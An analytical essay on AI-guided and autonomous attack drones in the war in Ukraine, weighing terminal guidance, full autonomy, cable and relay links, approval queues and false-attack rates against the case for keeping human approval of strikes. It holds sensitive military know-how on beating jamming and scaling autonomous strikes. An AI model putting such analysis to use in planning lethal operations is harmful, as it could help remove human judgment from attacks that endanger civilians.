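In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) describes six months as a volunteer on an FPV team in the Donbas. The team hit its intended target on 43% of sorties. Enemy jamming brought down 31%, and Ukrainian jamming that the team had not been warned about spoiled about 3% more. These figures exclude missions the team refused because of weather, technical faults or interference. Counting those, the success rate was between 20% and 30%, which implies that the team refused about 43 to 115 missions for every 100 it flew. Some of those refusals were due to interference, so jamming prevented more attacks than the 31% figure shows.

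### Locking on before the link drops

With terminal guidance, the pilot does the part of the job that needs a radio link before the drone reaches the jammer. Bondar describes how this works with the VGI-9, which manufacturers told her was one of the most widely used systems:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area, watching the video and a reading of signal quality.
2. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise mode. The drone holds its height, speed and direction until it comes out on the far side of the interference.
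3. The pilot finds a target on the screen and locks the software onto it.
4. The software takes over the steering, following the target from one video frame to the next and turning the drone to keep heading for it.
5. The drone enters the jammed zone, the link drops, and the drone flies on into the target.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its module of a camera and a small computer board cost about $50 to $100. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target. One algorithm then tracks the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

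This advantage depends on the drone locking on to its target from outside the jammer's range. CSIS gives an average recognition range of about a kilometre in combat and up to two in ideal conditions, which would be more than enough against a jammer with a 300-metre range. But a Ukrainian manufacturer quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, and called the technology "raw".

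With terminal guidance, the pilot still approves the attack by choosing the target before the link fails, but cannot call it off afterwards. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour takes 12 seconds to cross the last 300 metres, and if an ambulance pulls up beside the target in that time, nobody can stop the strike.

At longer range, the pilot's choice of target can be less precise. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex says in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) that he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without such a system. He said its software had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, so he could set a rough mark from two or three kilometres out and it would adjust to the vehicle. The pilot has clearly chosen the target if it is the only vehicle on the road, but if three are close together, the software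 may be making part of the choice.

### How much the hit rate rises

The most favourable figures come from Bondar at CSIS, who writes that autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance, raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%, so a unit can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These drone counts are consistent with the success rates, since a unit needs on average about eight drones per hit at a 12% hit rate (1 ÷ 0.12) and 1.3 at 75%.

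The evidence for these rates is that the people Bondar interviewed, who came from several military organisations and companies, agreed on them. Nobody ran a controlled comparison in which the same pilots attacked the same kinds of target with the software on and then off. Some of the companies sell drones or software, and the best pilots may have been among the first to get the new equipment.

The size of the gain also depends on who is flying. Frontline operators told Bondar that cheap FPV missions usually succeed 10–15% of the time, but that very skilled pilots reach 30–50%. A rise from 15% to 75% multiplies the number of hits by five. Jajcay's team already hit on 43% of its sorties, so reaching 75% would multiply its hits by about 1.7.

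The team's record allows a rough check. Enemy jammers brought down 31 of every 100 sorties, and 43 of the other 69 hit, or 62%. If terminal guidance had let the 31 jammed sorties do equally well, they would have added 19 hits and raised the overall hit rate from 43% to 62%, a big improvement but still short of 75%. Reaching 75% would require the computer to fly better than the pilots did. This is possible, since the pilots Bondar interviewed coped with signal delays of two or three seconds, and an onboard computer has no radio delay.

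Manufacturers claim better performance. ZIR says its kit can lock on from a kilometre away, strike within about 90 centimetres of the chosen point and hit vehicles moving at up to 64 kilometres an hour. The claimed maximum target speed for the VGI-9 is 80 kilometres an hour. These are sales claims, and a hit doesn't always destroy the target. Bondar notes that the software will usually get a drone to a tank but not reliably to its weakest point.

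The results have also been uneven. Video from January 2024 showed a Lancet, a Russian attack drone, locking onto an armoured vehicle and then swerving into a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The manufacturer who called the technology raw said it normally worked on fixed-wing drones but did poorly on quadcopters near the front.

Even if the 70–80% figure is right, a force can get most of this gain while keeping human approval, because a person had confirmed the target before the software took over. The Fourth Law plans five stages of autonomy: guiding a drone into a target (terminal guidance), dropping bombs automatically, finding targets automatically, navigating without satellites, and taking off and landing unaided. Only automatic target-finding could replace the pilot's choice of target. When the company spoke to CSIS, it was still testing that stage but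 was already mass-producing its terminal guidance.

### One hundred sorties

Full autonomy helps when the link fails before anyone has chosen a target. A drone with only terminal guidance then has nothing to lock onto, but a fully autonomous one can search for a target by itself.

This example uses illustrative numbers for 100 sorties against moving vehicles. When the pilot manages to choose a target, terminal guidance hits it 75% of the time. When the link drops too early for that, fully autonomous software finds and hits a proper target 50% of the time. It does worse because it has to search as well as steer.

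| Sorties that lose the link before the pilot chooses | Hits with terminal guidance | Hits that full autonomy adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| 80 | 15 | 40 | 55 |

In the first row, 80 drones get a target from the pilot and 60 of them hit. Full autonomy rescues 10 of the remaining 20 sorties, a gain of one sixth. In the second row only 20 drones get a target and 15 hit, and full autonomy nearly quadruples the total. The software is equally good in both rows. The number of extra hits is simply

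sorties that lose the link too early × hit rate of the software alone

This assumes that the force lets software choose only when the pilot can't. If it used software for every sortie, it would score 50 hits in both cases, far more than 15 but fewer than 60. At these hit rates, removing the pilot altogether increases hits only if more than a third of sorties lose the link before the pilot has chosen.

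How often that happens depends largely on where the enemy puts the jammers. Jamming around a tank cuts the link late, when the pilot has probably already seen the tank, while a jammer at the front line can cut it soon after launch. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained in 2024 that Russia was placing jammers along the front rather than near the targets. An enemy facing many drones with terminal guidance has good reason to do this, and the more he succeeds, the more valuable full autonomy becomes. The VGI-9's cruise mode partly solves the problem, since it can carry a drone through a narrow belt of jamming to a place where the pilot regains control.

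Jajcay did not record when the jammed drones, 31 in every 100, lost contact. If all 31 had lost it before the pilot found a target, full autonomy with a 50% hit rate would have added about 16 hits. If all 31 had lost it on the final approach, full autonomy would have added no hits beyond what terminal guidance could have achieved. Counting the missions that the team refused because of jamming could raise the gain.

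The example also depends on nobody being able to pick out the targets before launch. If an officer has approved an attack on a bridge or an oil refinery in advance, the drone needs no further instructions, even when its radio link is jammed. The same applies to a particular convoy if scouts have found it and the drone can recognise it. The case for full autonomy therefore rests on trucks, guns and launchers that turn up after the drone has left.

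### From prototypes to thousands of Hornets

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about half of one percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

That judgment soon went out of date. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI targeting reached short-range FPV drones on a large scale during 2025 and larger fixed-wing drones in 2026. From spring 2026, the fixed-wing drones were hitting Russian supply convoys far behind the front.

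The best-known of them is the Hornet, made by Perennial Autonomy, an American company owned by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. *Inside Ukraine's most disruptive deep strike battlefield weapon* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives its price as $5,000, its payload as 5 kilograms and its range as 200 kilometres. A defence source told the military publisher Janes in September 2026 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months (about 110 a day) against targets inside Russia, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*).

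Given those numbers, AI guidance is no longer experimental. It is less clear how often the Hornet chooses its own targets. Janes's reference book lists autonomous detection, tracking and engagement among its capabilities. Axe (2026) wrote in *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* that Hornets "autonomously hunt" for supply trucks up to 100 miles behind the front. But a Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most of Ukraine's drones flew pre-programmed routes to their targets, and that operators still controlled some of the drones aimed at the most valuable targets.

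In July 2026 the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin said that the Hornet's makers had left both the choice of target and the attack to software (Feshchuk, *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*, 2026). In October he dismissed the idea that the drone had "smart AI" and said that it ran preset navigation and recognition algorithms (Lenta.ru, *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли*, 2026). Both descriptions could be true, because quite simple recognition software can choose a truck as a target. Russian commentators also have an obvious interest in portraying the drone as indiscriminate. Ukraine's stated position is that a human must make every decision to strike.

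So the figure of 10,000 Hornets can't be used as a count of fully autonomous attacks. The source also gave no hit rate, and without a separate hit rate for each way of choosing a target, nobody can work out how much removing human approval contributed.

### The V2U and the missing modem

Russia's V2U, which reportedly picks its own targets, is a stronger case because examiners have studied its wreckage. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that they found a camera, an American Nvidia computer module that can run image-recognition software, and a router with a Ukrainian mobile operator's SIM card. A pilot could have flown the drone by hand through the phone network, so these early examples did not prove that software was choosing the targets.

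Bondar reports in CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) that V2U drones recovered in June and July 2025 still carried modems, but those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. The later drones come closer to proving that V2Us strike without human approval, because an operator could not have contacted them after launch.

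The missing modem shows only that no person intervened after launch, since a drone flying to stored coordinates wouldn't need one either. The argument that the V2U picks its own targets rests on its behaviour and its computer, which reportedly runs a common image-recognition network called YOLOv5. In May 2025 the Ukrainian radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us had circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk and then attacked vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. V2Us still had modems then, so a pilot might have been involved. The most convincing hardware evidence, the missing modem, comes from a later version of the drone. CSIS calls it "likely" that Russia has used a fully autonomous system in combat, which seems right.

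In their 2026 article on targeting software for CSIS, Bondar and Mande write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. They use "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a machine receives a goal and works out everything else, including its route, target and method of attack. The V2U does less. At Velykyi Burluk, the drones turned aside to attack while flying a mission that people had planned. The two statements are consistent because a weapon can be fully autonomous without doing everything itself, as the later V2U very probably is. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a similar case, in which a Swedish drone chose a target and bombed it but relied on a map that people had drawn.

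Russia has used the V2U on a modest scale. Beskrestnov estimated 30 to 50 launches a day in May 2025, when Russian factories were making about two million FPV drones a year, or 5,500 a day, based on the Institute for the Study of War's production figure. The cheap Molniya is more typical of Russian AI drones. Russia launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025 alone. An operator locks the drone onto a target, and simple image-tracking software completes the attack if the signal fails. The software doesn't have to identify the object. Like Ukraine, Russia first used AI widely in drones that left the choice of target to a person.

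### Keeping a person connected

A force that wants to keep human approval can also protect the link from jamming. In 2024 and early 2025, both armies put much of their effort into using cable for this because their image-recognition software was not ready.

A fibre-optic drone sends video and receives commands through a thin cable that it unwinds as it flies. Because it doesn't use radio, the enemy can't jam the link or find the drone by its signals. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports typical ranges of 10 to 25 kilometres for Russian drones, with some accounts of 50 or 65. The drone can fly along a trench or into a building without losing contact, and it can sit beside a road for hours while the pilot waits for a vehicle. The pilot can watch the target until impact, which terminal guidance under jamming doesn't allow.

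According to Jajcay, in 2025 a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio drone of similar range, and Ukraine was always short of them. The cable's weight slows the drone, and the cable can snag on obstacles. It can also tangle if the drone circles or doubles back, so a pilot who can see only one of two targets from a given direction may not be able to turn round for the other. But a link that can't be jammed is worth twice the price if radio drones are losing a third or more of their sorties. Jamming is therefore a fairly weak reason to remove human approval within cable range.

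Operators can also sometimes overcome jamming by improving the radio link. If a relay drone one kilometre from the attack drone retransmits the signal of a pilot 10 kilometres away, the signal arrives 100 times stronger. In the earlier example, this cuts the jammer's advantage from 2,500 to 25. If the radio also hops rapidly among 100 channels in an order the enemy doesn't know, the jammer has to spread its power over all of them, which leaves the operator's signal four times stronger than the jammer's on any one channel. Results with real radios and terrain are less predictable, and a relay is another aircraft to buy, fly and lose.

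Better radios have already worked in combat conditions. The American company Shield AI took its V-BAT reconnaissance drone to Ukraine in 2024, where it passed a test against seven powerful jammers running at once. Ukrainian forces then flew it about 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back the coordinates for a rocket strike, according to CSIS. People chose to attack the battery, and the link held long enough for them to do it. But a V-BAT is far larger and more expensive than an FPV drone, and frequency hopping was still rare on FPVs in mid-2025.

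Satellites can in principle connect an operator to a drone at any distance, which makes them the main alternative for targets beyond the reach of cable. The satellite link may cost more than the rest of a cheap drone. CSIS puts the basic Molniya at about $300 and the version with a satellite connection and better optics at about $5,000, as much as 16 or 17 basic ones. A satellite terminal would be a smaller share of the total cost of a Hornet, which already costs $5,000, or of a much more expensive missile. Satellite links can also fail under trees, and whoever runs the network can block service in a particular area.

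All of these links put some burden on the force that uses them. A force that needs no link can also jam freely, which isn't reflected in hit rates. Jajcay's team sometimes couldn't fly for hours because Ukrainian jammers were on, and when Russia switched on its own jammers, Russian radio drones couldn't fly either. An army whose drones were fully autonomous could jam all day and ground only the enemy's radio drones. Cable-guided drones offer the same freedom, but over much shorter distances.

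Given these alternatives, autonomy adds an advantage only against targets that are mobile, too far away for a cable, and in an area where radio and satellite links are unreliable or too expensive. Supply trucks 100 kilometres behind the front fit this description well, and they are among the targets that Hornets attack.

### Finding the way without satellites

A weapon without an operator can still be jammed. The American Excalibur artillery shell has no pilot or radio link to lose, but it steers by GPS. Russian interference cut its accuracy from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. Blocking satellite navigation or broadcasting false positions can defeat a fully autonomous drone in the same way, by making it search the wrong road for a truck it could otherwise recognise.

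A drone that loses GPS can estimate its position from its speed, direction and time in the air, but small errors add up. If its heading is off by one degree while it crosses the 60-kilometre belt of jammers, it comes out about a kilometre from where it should be.

The usual remedy is to compare camera images with stored pictures of the ground. Ukraine's long-range drones carry satellite and terrain data for routes with more than 1,000 waypoints. Russia's V2U has a 128-gigabyte drive, which Ukrainian intelligence thinks holds images for the same purpose, and a laser that measures its height above the ground. It has only one satellite-navigation module. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast* reports that Ukrainian intelligence sees this as a sign that the drone's designers had given up on satellite navigation.

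Radio noise can't disrupt camera-based navigation, but fog, darkness and snow can, and after months of shelling the landscape may no longer match the stored images. Flying height can also be a limit. The American company Skydio's system at first didn't work above 30 metres, because the ground below had too few clear features, but the company later raised the limit to 300 metres.

Camera navigation is just as useful to a force that still requires human approval for strikes. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone reportedly accounts for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, some of them more than 1,250 kilometres away. Before launch, analysts pick the refinery and write a 15-to-20-page plan. The drone flies parts of the route by itself, but an operator told CSIS that people still steer most of the final approach.

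## How many weapons one person can approve

According to CSIS, a strike by one cheap FPV drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people: a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides to attack. Factories can build drones faster than armies can train these crews. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Varenikova, 2026) reports that one Ukrainian company, SkyFall, can make 50,000 interceptor drones a month, and that training enough skilled pilots is the harder problem.

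The argument from scale starts from the premise that if the supply of people limits how many drones can fight at once, a force that needs fewer people per drone can fight with more of them. But human approval requires only the commander's decision, so software that takes over the pilot's job saves just as many pilots when an officer still approves each attack.

### From one drone per pilot to five

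Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give a simple formula for the number of robots one person can run, which they call fan-out:

fan-out = 1 + (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time it needs attention)

Ukraine's heavy bomber drones can hit targets 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, more than 25 minutes' flight each way. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that in a unit called Lasar's Group, software flies the route and the pilot connects for a few minutes to line up each strike. If the pilot spends five minutes on each strike and the round trip takes 50, the fan-out, or the number of drones one pilot can handle, is 1 + 50/5 = 11. In practice, the unit gives one pilot up to five bombers.

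The unit may not have more bombers to assign, but research on robot teams suggests that the formula overestimates how many one person can handle anyway. Olsen and Goodrich themselves warn that each robot takes more attention as the number of robots grows, because the operator has to work out which one needs help and remember what it was doing. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds the time that drones spend waiting for the operator, which can be long enough to make a mission fail. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people can handle. The robot's abilities set an upper limit, and people manage fewer robots than that when they misjudge how long they can leave one alone.

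Suppose that software also lines up the strike, and the officer only looks at the picture and approves it, which takes 15 seconds. The formula then gives 1 + 3,000/15 = 201 bombers. The real number would be far lower, for the same reasons, but the increase from 11 to 201 comes entirely from automating the flying and aiming, with the officer still approving every bomb.

Cargo flights involve no attack, so they give some indication of how much automated flying helps by itself. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a battalion whose drones fly to their destination as a group without GPS, with the operator taking manual control only for the final minutes. The battalion doubled its deliveries within a month.

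### When targets queue for a decision

Fan-out is an average, and targets don't arrive at even intervals. Several may turn up together and have to wait for the same officer. If an approval takes 15 seconds on average, one person can clear four a minute. When targets appear at random and some decisions take longer than others, the standard formula for a queue is

mean delay in minutes = 1 ÷ (approvals possible per minute − targets arriving per minute)

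At three targets a minute, the mean delay is one minute, with 45 seconds spent waiting and 15 deciding. At 3.8 targets a minute, the mean delay is five minutes. At four or more, the backlog keeps growing. The table also gives the share of targets lost if each stays in view for only a minute.

| Targets per minute | One approver: mean delay | Lost | Two approvers: mean delay | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
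| 2 | 30 seconds | 14% | 16 seconds | 2% |
| 3 | 1 minute | 37% | 17 seconds | 3% |
| 3.8 | 5 minutes | 82% | 19 seconds | 4% |
| 6 | No limit | Nearly all, eventually | 34 seconds | 17% |

Adding approvers greatly reduces the delay. At 3.8 targets a minute, a second person sharing the same queue cuts it from five minutes to 19 seconds.

If 100 drones find targets at the same moment, 25 people can approve all the attacks within a minute. Today's crews have three to six people per drone, so operating 100 drones would take 300 to 600 people, and 25 approvers are about 4% to 8% of that number. Approvers don't have to be near the front either. Several Ukrainian companies already sell systems that let pilots in Kyiv fly missions elsewhere, and approvers in a quiet sector could help a busy one in the same way. Remote approval requires a working link to each drone, which jamming may prevent.

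The calculation also depends on each review taking 15 seconds. If a proper review takes a minute, the same attack needs 100 approvers, a third of the smaller of the two crews. An officer who handles 3.8 requests a minute is busy 95% of the time, which is too busy to make careful decisions for a whole shift. Planning for two a minute would be more sensible.

### One approval for a whole group

An officer can also approve several attacks at once. OFFSET, a DARPA programme, ran the largest trials of one person directing many machines. It started in 2017 and held six field experiments, aiming to give small infantry units large teams of robots, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021).

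Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the last of these exercises, held in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Their team's swarms had up to 139 aerial and 44 ground vehicles, plus up to 100 simulated ones. A commander in a virtual-reality headset chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software could pick the vehicles and plan their routes. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and speech, and an algorithm used these to estimate workload every five seconds. About 3% of the 12,181 estimates were above the overload threshold.

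On the day visitors came to watch, one commander sent out 74 of 91 real vehicles in 35 minutes, and 16% of the workload estimates showed overload. Workload peaked when the commander was writing new orders, freeing vehicles that had blocked one another, or working out which ones the mock enemy had disabled. After the visitors left, the share of estimates showing overload fell to 5%.

Both commanders had helped develop the system over four years, so they were not typical soldiers. Other people changed the batteries and watched for accidents. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by another OFFSET team, lists five human roles, including a "swarm health engineer" and field support staff. So although one person gave the orders, the swarm needed other people to keep it running safely.

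OFFSET also did not test whether one person can approve a hundred attacks. Printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, and each vehicle's computer looked up the tag's number in a table, so nobody had to judge whether a person was a fighter. Shane Clark of Raytheon BBN, the company that led the team, said in Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* that the operator was "interacting with things as a collective, not as individuals". That works well for moving a swarm around a town, but approving an attack often depends on the individual case.

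Swarms in combat have been much smaller. *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in To Vima, describes Ukrainian attacks that used software from a local company, Swarmer. An officer whose unit had used it more than a hundred times said that he usually flew three drones at once and that others had flown up to eight. Swarmer had tested the software with 25. In a common operation, the operator marks a zone and orders the drones to attack when they find an enemy position there. One drone scouts and two carry bombs, and the software chooses which of the two drops its bombs and when.

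The mission takes three people (a planner, an operator and a navigator) instead of the nine it would take without the software, which reduces the crew from three people per drone to one. If the same three people can manage eight drones, the crew falls to about 0.4 people per drone. However, the exchange of data between drones overloaded the network at one stage. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports more than 100,000 missions with Swarmer's technology since April 2024, but that figure does not show how many drones flew together.

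Swarmer says that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger. How much that person decides depends on what they know when marking the zone. An operator who draws a line around a trench that scouts have already found has chosen the target. But if the operator draws a line around a wood for the drones to search, they have approved only the search, and the software chooses what to attack.

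A reasonable test is whether the approver knows what is in the group and could remove any target from it. If software can add targets the approver didn't know about, the approver is deciding to send a fully autonomous weapon rather than choosing its targets. The Pentagon's rule on target groups makes a similar distinction.

By this test, an approval also gets worse with age. Suppose a new vehicle drives into the zone every ten minutes on average. An approval that lasts five minutes has a 39% chance of covering a vehicle the officer never saw, and one that lasts an hour is almost certain to. Shorter approvals are safer but bring back the queue. One person can renew 100 zones every hour, which takes fewer than two decisions a minute, but renewing them every five minutes takes 20 decisions a minute and at least six people.

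*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that this concern with individual targets is a mistake, and that "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates about regulation, assumes micromanagement. Its model is mission command, in which a commander sets the aim, the limits and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. Officers do give people such broad orders. But mission command depends on trust and shared understanding, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves conclude that machines can meet several of its principles only in some contexts.

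### The last click in air defence

Interceptor drones come closest to leaving the operator with only the approval. Ukraine uses them against Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. In 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that an interceptor had shot down a Shahed with 95% of the process automated. According to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*, the operator selects the target with a single click, and the interceptor flies to it, recognises it and steers into it. Varenikova identifies the maker as MaXon, a start-up founded in 2025.

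SkyFall's system still requires more from the pilot. In a demonstration that Varenikova watched, the software detected a replica Shahed long before the pilot could have and put a green square around it. The pilot flew closer, set the software to follow the target, and pressed a button for the final attack. One pilot could handle only one interception at a time.

Automating an interceptor's flight saves far more than removing the remaining click would. CSIS counts about 5,300 Shahed-type drones launched at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, or 171 a day. In a much heavier raid, 500 might arrive in an hour. If each interception occupied a pilot for ten minutes, more than 80 pilots would be needed at once. If each took one 15-second click, three people sharing a queue could keep up, with a mean delay of 23 seconds. A jet-powered Shahed at 550 kilometres an hour flies about 3.5 kilometres in that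 time. Automating the flight would therefore save some 80 pilots, and removing the click as well would save only three more people and those 3.5 kilometres.

A government could still let software attack Shaheds by itself and require human approval for every other target. SkyFall is testing interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects a raid. Exempting Shaheds from approval would keep all of the gain from scale in air defence, where the target is fairly distinctive and has nobody on board, but would add nothing against trucks or soldiers, which are harder cases. SkyFall's software has also locked onto a colleague walking in a forest, then waited for the pilot's order, but telling friendly soldiers from enemy ones remains a major challenge.

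Automating more doesn't always save labour. Yevhen Lesin, of a Ukrainian drone brigade, told reporters that launching interceptors automatically from ground robots takes more people. For now, the US Army still requires a person to approve firing. Oliverio (2026), in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, reports that a counter-drone turret in an August trial at Fort Bragg fired only with human authorisation.

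### Why numbers count for more than their share

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out why large forces do better than their size suggests. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* summarises his result: a force twice as large had once been twice as powerful, but with modern firepower it was four times as powerful. Twice as many units fire twice as many shots, and the enemy's fire is spread over twice as many targets, so each unit lasts longer. Multiplying the two effects gives Lanchester's square law:

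strength = effectiveness of each unit × (number in action)²

If 100 drones fight 50 equally good ones until one side has none left, about 87 of the 100 survive, because 100² − 50² is roughly 87². It is hard to make up for such a large difference in numbers with better weapons. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* gives the example of Germany's Me 262 jet, which was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs cancel that advantage.

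Under the law, a shortage of operators weakens a force more than a comparable delay in approving attacks. If a fifth of a force's drones go unused because nobody is available to operate them, its strength falls by 36%. If all of them fly but each loses a fifth of its attacks waiting for approval, its strength falls by only 20%. Advocates of full autonomy are therefore right that crew size matters a great deal, but the relevant figure is the share of the crew whose job is to approve attacks.

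This example uses an invented unit of 100 people. Today each drone needs four people. With better software, one person can launch and maintain four drones, and each drone finds a target every ten minutes. An approver who spends half the time deciding can cover 20 drones. In the group case, one 30-second decision covers five targets. In the defined-objects case, half the targets are enemy drones, which the software may attack by itself.

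| Arrangement | Drones in action | Share of the gain in numbers | Strength compared with full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's crews | 25 | 0% | 0.4% |
| Approval of each target | 333 | 82% | 69% |
| Automatic attack on enemy drones only | 364 | 90% | 83% |
| Approval of groups of five | 370 | 92% | 86% |
| Full autonomy | 400 | 100% | 100% |

Most of the increase comes from the software, but removing individual approval still adds 20% more drones, which makes the unit 44% stronger under the square law. The gain is larger when the other jobs need fewer people. If one person could launch and maintain 20 drones instead of four, the unit would have 1,000 drones with individual approval and 2,000 without it, and the fully autonomous force would be four times as strong.

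These figures are an upper bound, because the square law holds only when every unit can attack any enemy and move on to another after destroying one. Drones scattered along a front, or coming through a narrow gap one by one, can't combine their fire, so their strength is closer to proportional to their numbers. The law also doesn't fit drones that blow themselves up on their first target.

For such one-way weapons, the salvo equations of the American naval officer Wayne Hughes fit better. In their simplest form, the number that get through is the number arriving together minus the number the defence can stop. If the defence can stop 15, then five of 20 drones get through, but 25 of 40 do. *The Coming Swarm* (Scharre, 2014) argues more generally that large numbers of cheap systems can overwhelm a defence in this way. If a slow approval queue splits the 40 drones into two waves of 20 and the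 defenders have time to reload in between, only ten get through. To prevent this, an officer must approve the targets before launch, or the force needs enough approvers to clear them all at once.

A military can also run out of money for drones before it runs out of people to control them. Andrii Chulyk, who runs the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, estimated that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for a piloted night-flying FPV with automatic lock-on. The same budget would buy only a quarter to a third as many swarm drones. His company, which sells autonomy modules, argues that one automated drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on difficult missions. Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law prefers to add automatic lock-on to cheap drones, which he says makes them two to four times as effective and leaves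 the choice of target with the pilot.

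## What errors and enemy deception take away

Speed, independence from radio links and larger numbers help a force only if its weapons attack real targets. If a drone dives on a farm tractor instead of an enemy truck, the attacker has wasted the drone, the truck is still in use, and the farmer may be dead. A person who approves attacks will prevent some of these mistakes and make a few new ones. The harm from removing approval is therefore the difference between the errors that occur when the software works alone and those that occur when a person checks the same software.

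### Counting false attacks

If software flags 95% of the military trucks its camera sees and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, the share of flagged objects that are real targets depends on how common military trucks are. If 100 of 100,000 objects are military trucks, the software flags 95 of them and 999 other objects, so only about 9% of the 1,094 flagged objects are real targets. If half of the objects are military trucks, about 99% of the flagged objects are real targets.

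The general formula is

share of flags that are real = (p × h) ÷ [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the share of objects that are targets, h is the share of targets the software flags, and f is the share of other objects it flags by mistake.

| Objects that are targets | Flags that are real | False attacks per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 104 |
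| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 1,052 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10,525 |

The software is the same in every row, so a general who knows only the 95% and 1% figures can't tell whether a weapon will make one mistake for every hundred correct attacks or ten mistakes for every correct attack.

This raises costs even for a force that cares nothing for civilians. If each drone costs $5,000, like the Hornet, and destroys whatever it dives on, an attack costs just over $5,000 per truck in the first row and about $58,000 per truck in the fourth.

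Now add an officer who looks at every flagged picture, rejects 90% of the false flags, and wrongly rejects 5% of the real ones. These rates are invented. For 100 real targets:

| Objects that are targets | Software alone | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95 real attacks, 1 false | 90 real, almost none false |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 real attacks, 999 false | 90 real, 100 false |

Requiring an officer's approval reduces hits by about five in each place. It prevents one false attack in the first place and about 900 in the second. But the officer in the second place needs more than four and a half hours to check 1,094 pictures at 15 seconds each.

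The officer may also reject fewer than 90% of the false flags. People who work with a machine that is usually right tend to stop checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. If the officer rejects only 20% of the false flags, about 800 mistaken attacks still go ahead.

A commander can reduce false attacks without changing the software by sending the weapon somewhere with few harmless objects, such as a supply road that civilians no longer use. The drone could also look twice, from different angles. If the two looks were independent, the false-flag rate would fall from 1% to 0.01%, and 90% of flags would be real even if only one object in a thousand were a target. The looks are seldom independent, because a tractor pulling a covered trailer looks much like an army truck from several directions.

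### When the battlefield differs from the training data

Developers measure figures like 95% and 1% in tests, and these hold only while the battlefield resembles the test. Image-recognition software learns from thousands of labelled pictures which patterns of shape and shade go with the word "truck". Snow, smoke, fire damage or a new vehicle model can change those patterns. In Ukraine, Russian crews have welded sheet-metal sheds over their tanks to protect them from drones, making them look more like barns than like the tanks in older training pictures.

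Engineers call a system brittle when its performance drops sharply in unfamiliar conditions. ARI gives the example of Maven, whose image recognition was trained mainly on pictures taken in the Middle East and Afghanistan. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Americans tried to use Maven to follow refugee movements there, but it was not much use until they added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

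Bad weather can greatly increase the share of attacks aimed at the wrong objects. Suppose it cuts the share of trucks the software finds from 95% to 60% and raises the share of other objects the software mistakes for trucks from 1% to 5%. If one object in ten is a truck, the share of flagged objects that are trucks drops from 91% to 57%.

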